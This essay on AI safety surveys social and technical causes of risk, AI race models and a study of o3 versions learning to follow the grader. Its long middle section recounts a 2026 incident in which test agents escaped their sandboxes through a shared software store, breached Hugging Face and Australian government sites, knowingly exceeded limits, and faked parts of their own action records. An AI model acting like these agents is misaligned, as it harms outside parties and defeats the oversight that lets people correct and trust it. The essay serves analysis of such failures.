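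*Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) distinguishes more carefully between problems caused by the technology and problems caused by capitalism. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. Mixing up facts, by contrast, is a technological problem. Sanders and Schneier point to Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions trained on licensed data with renewable power, as proof that AI does not have to serve private profit.

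Technical and social causes are harder to separate in practice. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, and Sanders and Schneier blame developers for choosing to train models to please them. Commercial motives probably contribute. But a public laboratory that trained its models on user ratings would also reward flattery, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

Nick Couldry, who studies media and data at the London School of Economics, takes the technical danger more seriously than many critics on the left. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), he discusses a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check what it is doing. Couldry concludes that a reasonable society would stop developing such systems. He calls capitalism the underlying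 disease, because companies and countries build powerful AI almost entirely for profit and competitive advantage.

The motive Couldry describes is real, and Pachocki defended continued development as the only way to stay at the frontier. But commercial companies sometimes hold back. As Couldry acknowledges, OpenAI withdrew a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks after Pachocki's warning. A laboratory without a profit motive would also have just as much trouble working out a model's true aims from its reasoning.

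O'Neill and colleagues offer the most detailed remedies. The table covers only how each remedy would affect the risk of losing control of an AI system.

| Remedy | How it could help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit or public ownership | Less reason to release a system early to earn money | Rivalry between states, and the same training methods |
| One international laboratory, like the physics centre CERN | No race among its members | Countries that stay out, and control of the laboratory itself |
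| Limits on computing power | Slower progress, which leaves more time for safety research | Better methods that need less computing power |
| Tools that answer questions, instead of agents that act | Fewer chances for a system to do harm by itself | Users who connect a tool to other software and let it act |
| Goals of "enough" instead of "as much as possible" | Less reason to pursue one goal to extremes | A system that has learned the wrong goal |
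| Job guarantees and limits on income | Less hardship and inequality | Nearly all of the control problem |

Limits on computing power and a preference for tools would probably help most, and neither requires ending economic growth. Changing who owns the developers would help less than its supporters hope. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but set up a profit-seeking arm four years later because it needed far more money for computing. Public ownership doesn't guarantee care either. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory accidentally released anthrax over the city of Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people.

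Still, these remedies could reduce the risk indirectly. A developer under less pressure can spend longer on tests and cancel a release that fails them, but this only helps if the tests can detect the problem.

### The argument that safety work is dangerous

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, three philosophers, take the critique further than most of its supporters would. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk will help her climb higher, but it will not stop her from falling eventually, so the kind thing is to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

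1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They count only events that directly kill at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because they do not become more dangerous over time.

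The table below shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll of a failure doubles every year. After ten years, researchers find a way to prevent all failures. The table gives the average number of deaths for different yearly chances of failure. In the middle column, the first failure ends AI development, while in the last column development continues and can fail again.

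| Chance of failure each year | Deaths if the first failure ends development | Deaths if development continues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.1 million |
| 10% | 445,000 | 1.0 million |
| 1% | 94,000 | 102,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The middle column partly supports Cappelen and colleagues, because it shows that moderate safety can be worse than none. Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 10% makes the expected toll about nine times worse, because the early disaster that would have stopped development becomes less likely. But cutting it to 0.1% makes the toll smaller than at 50%.

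So the argument depends on whether failure is certain. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, a failure will almost certainly happen eventually. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of a failure ever happening is below 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast, because fallible people have to write the rules and operate the off switches, and because precision gets harder as it nears perfection, while causing damage requires none. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't show that failure is certain.

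Another response is to reject the second premise by limiting the damage. Cappelen and colleagues admit that handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she fell. A system that operators can isolate quickly might work similarly.

The last column of the table suggests a third reply: the first failure may not stop anyone. In that case, safety measures help at every level, because the disasters they prevent would not have protected us from later ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI that seems safe attracts more money, which brings the final catastrophe closer. This form of risk compensation is a fair worry about some safety work. For example, safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made it possible to turn an erratic text predictor into ChatGPT. But research that reveals a danger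 works differently, because it warns people instead of reassuring them.

### Learning to please the grader

The best reply to the social critique is that developers with better motives would still lack the necessary technical knowledge. Suppose a citizens' assembly decides that AI should be honest, and a well-funded public laboratory with no competitors tries to build an honest system. The staff would still have to turn honesty into scores for a training program, and the system may learn something other than honesty from those scores.

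Højmark and colleagues, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether this happens. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from four points in a training run that aimed only at making it more capable, with no safety training. Because the grader normally rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves like one that does what the developers want. The researchers therefore had to test the models in cases where satisfying the grader conflicted with doing what the developers wanted.

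They did so with invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate behavior they had read about. If the first copy then used more single quotation marks than the second, the model was following the grader.

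Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

The researchers then ran a more serious test than the one involving punctuation. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

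| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it saw any of the documents, so the 9% is more revealing. The model could keep its promise, and mostly did when the documents said that the grader would reward this. A test of falsified reports produced a similar pattern.

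Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. The influence of the grader's preference on a simple choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly with short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not notice. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results are also weak evidence about the product that OpenAI released. But the researchers could explain their findings without appealing to corporate greed. Attending to the grader earns high scores on almost any task, so a public laboratory that used the same method should expect the same tendency.

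Social causes still affect how strong the tendency becomes. Companies do a lot of reinforcement learning on programming partly because customers pay for programming tools, and a developer with more time could look for other methods. O'Neill and colleagues favour a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a "scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. Finding out whether it works would still require technical research.

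### From a technical view to a political demand

Like Cremer and Kemp, Pi argues in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* that alignment researchers take the arrival of advanced AI for granted. Pi also objects that AI companies pay for much of the research and that governments invite mainly experts to their safety summits. Elsner (2025), who reviewed the paper, wondered whether the missing criticism already exists among scholars who avoid the label "AI safety". If so, decision-makers may be listening to only one of two groups, which is a different problem from a lack of research.

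The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, is the clearest exception to Pi's first charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with two others in 2000 to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. He then came to believe that such a system would not share human values by default, and the institute spent most of its effort on the technical problem. It still sees the danger as almost entirely technical. MIRI (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the builder is a corporation, a cooperative or a democracy.

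Yet MIRI now calls for a halt to all AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem. Its governance team compared four ways governments could respond to advancing AI and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). The team has also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. Yudkowsky considers some developers more responsible than others, but says in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* that the law should treat them all the same.

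Großmann quotes MIRI's demand for a halt as an example of the mistake he criticises, because it implies that development could safely resume once somebody had solved alignment. He has a point about what would follow a halt. But he also warns that waiting for a solution could delay measures that society already needs, and MIRI is not waiting for one. He gives no example of such a delay, and the field's governance staff has recently grown faster than its technical staff.

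Whether a technical view discourages political action seems to depend on how soon people expect a technical solution. MIRI thinks one is far off, so its technical analysis leads it to call for a treaty. A developer who expects to solve alignment within a few years has a reason to keep building AI and an argument to use against regulators.

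## The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools and work through a task over many steps. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. They did little lasting damage, but loss of control over AI is one of the catastrophes that safety researchers fear most, and OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".

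### From a missing file to Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions away from the outside world. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in an internal software store that many agents shared, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, which turned the store into a message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time.

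OpenAI's longer technical report describes another missed chance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software, and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy activity crashed the software store. Engineers rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about, but the leaders did not grasp what the message board meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

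Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research took part in its investigation.

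Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and says the company found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI's security team received its own alert only on 19 July, the day agents took full control of one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and told the public on 21 July.

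Other intrusions came to light later. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) lists attempts in May and June on a university library, an American public data site and two Australian agencies. These agents were gathering data for ordinary tasks, not taking a hacking test. On 18 June, one of them got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agent reached some non-public files but no individual medical records.

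*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August but did not tell the government until September, when it used a general email address. The company apologised on 28 September for the breaches and its response. Four days later, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reported another breach.

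### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

METR describes the attack as a misalignment incident. The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the right answers without doing the tasks. They believed an automated grader would also check how they got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack did not help them.

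Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might lead to a solution. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. METR found that agents had also faked parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

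On this account, the problem began in training. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company later reviewed the training and found that cheating and probing for weaknesses had become more common, and that some of this behaviour had earned rewards. Had OpenAI acted on this explanation beforehand, it would have removed impossible tasks, rewarded agents for reporting them, and looked for cheating during training. It now plans to do more of all three. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers trace the agents' motives back to training.

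Making agents better behaved would help, but perhaps not enough when there are so many of them. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during this test. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, about seven of the 700 would have remained. Seven agents might have achieved little without the others, but a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face. Safety at this scale also requires effective containment and people monitoring the agents.

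### The warnings before the attack

On 29 September The New York Times published a different explanation, which Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack, two employees had emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, who spoke anonymously, the company added no safeguards.

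If executives had acted on those emails, the most obvious change would have been to monitor the tests. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs, but not on these tests. The company says it relaxed safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That justifies switching off filters that block hacking, since they would hide what a model can do. It doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, because software that only reads the model's reasoning doesn't affect the results. Haste more plausibly explains it, though the emails alone cannot prove this.

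OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because engineers had improved the monitor using what they learned from the attack. An alarm also helps only if staff act on it, and when they received one on 27 June, they let the test continue.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and has slowed some of its research, according to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). His reply, as summarised there, does not address what the executives told the two employees. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the intrusions accidents that happened during tests of experimental models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). He blamed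 flawed testing procedures that the company has since dropped.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, accepts both explanations. He told the newspaper that OpenAI's security was poor and that its careless training had made the models prone to dangerous behaviour. He thought other companies were little better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their agents left tests and attacked outside computers. Those cases don't support one explanation over the other, since the companies use similar training methods and face similar commercial pressure. OpenAI has reported the most incidents, which may be because its security is weaker, because it searched more thoroughly, or both.

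### How accident investigators trace a failure

People who study industrial accidents have long dealt with failures that have both mechanical and human causes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), published in July, the month of the attack, applies the methods of accident research to AI. It argues that safety depends on a whole system of people, machines and incentives, so good scores for a model, such as a high AUC (a common measure of accuracy), cannot establish that it is safe to use.

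One of its cases is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Investigators first found that a rubber seal in a booster rocket had stiffened in the cold and failed. They then asked why NASA had launched in such weather. Engineers had warned against it, but earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, and managers had come to treat the damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The managers also made their decision under pressure to keep to a flight schedule that NASA had promised and could barely meet.

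The same three levels fit the events at OpenAI:

| Level | Challenger | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A seal stiffened in the cold | Agents ignored limits they had recognised |
| Organisation | Engineers' warnings did not stop the launch | Staff saw signs in May and June but let testing continue |
| Incentives | Pressure to keep to the flight schedule | Pressure to release models on time, according to The New York Times |

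NASA's later history supports the critics of technical fixes. Engineers redesigned the joint, and its seals never destroyed another shuttle. But in 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had again come to accept it. The investigators blamed NASA's culture and schedule pressure as well as the foam. The same social conditions had produced a new danger after engineers fixed the first. NASA had also created a new safety office after Challenger, but this organisational remedy failed where the new joint succeeded. The investigators found that the office lacked the independence to do its job.

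Kroll and colleagues explain that such reforms often fail because they let people object without also giving them the protection, access to information and real influence over decisions that they need. The two OpenAI employees were free to write to executives but could not delay a test.

The paper is less convincing when it treats surprising behaviour by AI as much like surprises in older software. AI agents can look for a way around a fix, which a mechanical part such as a seal cannot do. OpenAI closed the agents' known routes to the internet on 5 and 6 July, and the agents had found a new one by 8 July. The critics expect a social cause to keep producing harm by new routes, but here a tendency the agents had learned in training produced harm by a new route within days. Accident research helps explain why nobody stopped the agents, but explaining why they kept trying requires research on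 training.

### What the official accounts left out

Calling the intrusions "misalignment" could have made a failure of management look like a research problem. METR's report comes closest to doing this, but mostly because of the terms of its investigation. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs its staff had seen in May. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its internal investigation was also out of scope. METR lists these limits. It also says it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting choices, though it stands by its conclusions.

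OpenAI published its own report the same day, 26 August, which filled part of the gap. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that early signs should have led to a faster response, and Axios put those signs in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Readers could therefore learn about the organisational failures from the company itself, alongside pages of detail on misalignment.

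But the report describes what staff failed to do in much more detail than why they failed to do it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticised the report for including none of the employees' reasoning. The public learned about the release deadlines only a month later, from emails that reporters had seen. So the official accounts covered the agents in depth and the organisation in part, but left out the incentives. This fits Collingwood's point about causes, since METR and OpenAI's engineers concentrated on what they knew how to change. The omission matters because a company that blamed only its models and procedures would have no reason to question its timetable.

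### What changed afterwards

Most of the changes came from OpenAI, and they go beyond technical repairs:

| Who | What they did | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolated its sandboxes more strictly and cut their access to the internet | Escape |
| OpenAI | Expanded training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken, and began building training to make them distrust unauthorised orders | The agents' behaviour |
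| OpenAI | Began monitoring all training runs and set rules for who can stop one | Missed warnings |
| OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models and moved 5–10% of its computing power from training to safety | Speed of development |
| Hugging Face | Replaced stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to the police | Damage from the attack |
| JFrog, which makes the software store | Worked with OpenAI on fixes for the flaws the agents had used | Escape |
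| Australian government | Opened a forensic investigation and began considering new laws | Accountability |

The most important organisational change is that staff are now expected to pause an activity after a severe alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, they had needed a reason to stop the test. Kroll and colleagues similarly recommend agreeing in advance that certain warnings will be decisive. The rule would not have helped the two employees, though, because they were warning that monitoring was missing, and missing monitoring cannot trigger an alert.

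The technical explanation did not stop OpenAI from changing its timetable, and the pause slowed development at considerable cost to the company. But OpenAI still decides when it is confident enough to resume, and it has the same commercial reasons to hurry as before. Its new rules also do not bind its rivals, although a White House accord followed.

Chen said in an interview in late September that the known escapes all belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June and involved the same few models. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that agents had again reached the internet without permission for the first time since it introduced its preventive measures.

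## The race between AI developers

OpenAI paused some of its training after the intrusions, but nothing obliged its rivals to do the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that competition could lead people to use AI systems they have good reason to distrust. He broke the danger into six steps and guessed how likely each one was by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

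1. People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation and outperform the best humans at important work (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build a system that won't seek power against its makers' wishes than one that will but still looks attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
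5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are guesses, but because the catastrophe needs all six steps, halving the probability of any one step halves the total. A technical advance that cut the third step from 40% to 20% would reduce the risk as much as a political change that cut the second from 80% to 40%.

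Incentives also affect the third step, since a dangerous system only has to look good enough to release. Carlsmith pointed out that the developer gets the profit and prestige while everyone shares the risk, that waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage when rivals are close, and that one reckless developer among many is enough to release a dangerous system. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and would be worth $600 billion after releasing a new system but nothing after a catastrophe. If it considers only its shareholders' money, it should accept up to a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, because 5/6 of 600 is 500. If a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, holding back removes only part of the risk, and the company still loses customers.

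### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition between AI developers affects safety. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

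Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a developer, and a disaster is worth 0. Losing without a disaster is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A rival's victory is therefore as good as winning when e = 0 and as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose all the developers know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the argument runs as follows:

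1. The rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Doing so is worth about s − d to the rival, because it wins but may cause a disaster.
2. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s to the rival.
3. The rival therefore stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead, d, is 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% when e = 1 and 60% when e = 0.5.

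More competitors make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a formula from the original paper to calculate the average risk. The formula gives an 83% chance of disaster with two developers and 92% with five, if capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that telling developers where they stand can increase the danger, because those who learn that they are nearly level have almost no lead to give up for safety.

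In the original model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. A simple extension, not in the 2016 paper, lets each unit of safety reduce speed by c units. The rival must then set its safety level below s − d/c to overtake, so the leader's safety level becomes d/(ce), again with a maximum of 1. Halving c therefore has the same effect on the leader's safety level as halving enmity. The table shows the chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2.

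| Cost of safety | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0% |

This supports the defenders of technical work, because making safety less burdensome reduces the danger even if the developers remain as hostile. It also gives them a reason to want political work, since the two together achieve much more than either alone. But both depend on one developer being ahead. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, halving both the burden of safety and the enmity still leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If two developers are exactly level, safety falls to zero unless it imposes no burden.

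Bova and colleagues studied a way to reduce enmity by contract. Under a "windfall clause", developers promise in advance to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes, so that they lose less if a rival wins. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1, and developers value a dollar given to these causes as much as 80 cents they keep. Pledging half the windfall then lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 64%, and pledging five-sixths removes the danger. Companies could be persuaded to sign if the clause took effect only once all of them had joined. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to ignore the courts and keep the money.

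### When a small advantage wins everything

Making safety cheaper helps much less if the fastest developer wins the whole prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers either always take precautions or never do. A developer that takes none moves s times as fast as a careful one and always beats it, but has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

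Suppose the prize is large, skipping precautions makes a developer s times as fast, and p is the risk of disaster from skipping them. All developers would be better off taking precautions if p is above 1 − 1/s, but skipping them still spreads if p is below 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, those limits are 33% and 78%. At any risk between them, developers end up in a race that leaves them all worse off.

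If engineers reduce the delay from precautions until skipping them adds only 10% to a developer's speed, the upper limit falls only from 78% to 70%, because a developer with even a slight advantage still wins everything. Reducing the delay therefore does little to stop recklessness in this model, though it helps a great deal in the 2016 model.

Which model fits AI better may change over time. So far, several AI companies with similar products have found customers, so a narrow lead hasn't been decisive. A narrow lead could matter far more once AI systems do most of the research that improves them, because it might then grow quickly.

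Han and colleagues also tested incentives. Careful developers could penalize reckless ones with actions that slowed them down, such as reporting them or refusing to work with them, or reward other careful developers by helping them move faster. Penalties worked where private and public interests conflict, but unlike rewards, they could also hold back useful development where the risk was low.

### Safety research during a race

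A more detailed model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), includes research that continues during the race. The model has three developers in a dangerous period of rapid progress, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses half its computing power to make its models more capable, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

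Gan takes these two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and uses them as inputs to a scenario, so the results show how the parts of the model interact, not how likely a catastrophe is. The table gives the chance of catastrophe when every developer devotes the same share of its computing to safety research. The last column assumes a common rule on speed, under which all three developers devote the same share of computing to capability research, set to maximise their combined expected profits.

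| Computing spent on safety | Developers race | Common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in safety research therefore lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, and adding a common rule lowers it by another 50. This supports the critics less than the size of the second effect suggests, because the rule comes close to halting capability research. With safety at 5%, it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing and extends the period from 18 months to 69. If the rule can add no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

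Better safety research can do about as much as that one-year delay. If each month of safety research taught developers twice as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 44% even while they raced. Risk compensation would cancel part of the benefit, because developers who feel safer race faster. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, for instance, the risk would fall to 63% if nobody changed speed. The developers instead raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Critics are therefore right that developers would trade some of the added safety for speed, but in the cases Gan tested with this model, the extra speed cancels only 26% to 34% of the gain.

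The value of delay also depends on safety research. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. If safety research produced no new knowledge, delay would only prolong that danger, and even developers acting together would have no reason to slow down. A campaign for a slowdown would therefore reduce the benefit of slowing down if it drove people out of safety research.

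Gan also calculates how much a month's delay must reduce accumulated risk before a developer will accept it. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points, but the three acting together require only 0.25. Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the fear of losing the commercial lead, 0.5 from each developer ignoring the harm it may do to the others, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience for profit. But Gan set the strength of the competition so that developers would choose to spend half their computing on capability research. The model therefore can't show that competition is this strong, only how strong it would have to be to explain such behaviour.

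Other parts of the scenario bear on what companies and governments might do:

- With two racing developers the chance of catastrophe is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. That is an argument for letting companies merge, but a merger would also concentrate the power that a small group might use to take over a government.
- If all developers published their findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real companies publish late and keep much of their research private. Gan also leaves out people who might misuse the published methods.
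- If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule by itself, its rivals lower their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

A common excuse for not slowing down is that unilateral restraint is a "strategic liability", as a commentary in Fortune (2026) called it. In the model's last result, the developer who slows down does probably lose the prize, but everyone else is safer. The risk falls much less than it would under a common rule, but nearly as much as it would if all three developers had to spend 25% of their computing on safety. It is uncertain whether rivals would really slow down, because with a smaller prize they might speed up instead.

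All these numbers are smaller if the starting risk is lower. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Competition also explains less of the difference, slightly less than half on average.

### A race game with real players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested whether people behave this way, which equations can't show. In the experiment, 338 people played an online game for small amounts of money. Each person ran a company racing one competitor. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

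Unsafe development also earned players more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player chose safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

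A winner who had developed unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between three groups. The table shows how often people chose unsafe development from the second round on, and what each player could expect to earn if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Unsafe choices | Earnings if both are always safe | Earnings if both are always unsafe |
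|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

In the third group, two players who always chose unsafe development would expect to earn about an eighth as much as two who always chose safety. People still chose unsafe development more than half the time. One reason may be that a player who always chooses safety against someone who never does will always lose the race, and can expect to earn only about 5 units.

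Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose unsafe development. When they then looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high after a competitor's unsafe choice as after a safe one.

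The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen safety, players who were ahead took fewer risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these patterns don't prove cause and effect.

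The experiment supports the idea that recklessness spreads among competitors, but it does not measure what competition adds, because every player had a competitor. It also doesn't show how much technical work would help, because no group got a cheaper or faster way to be safe. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas a real catastrophe would hurt everyone, so real developers bear a smaller share of the harm from their own risks than these players did.

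### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies building or deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

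1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls as well.
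4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

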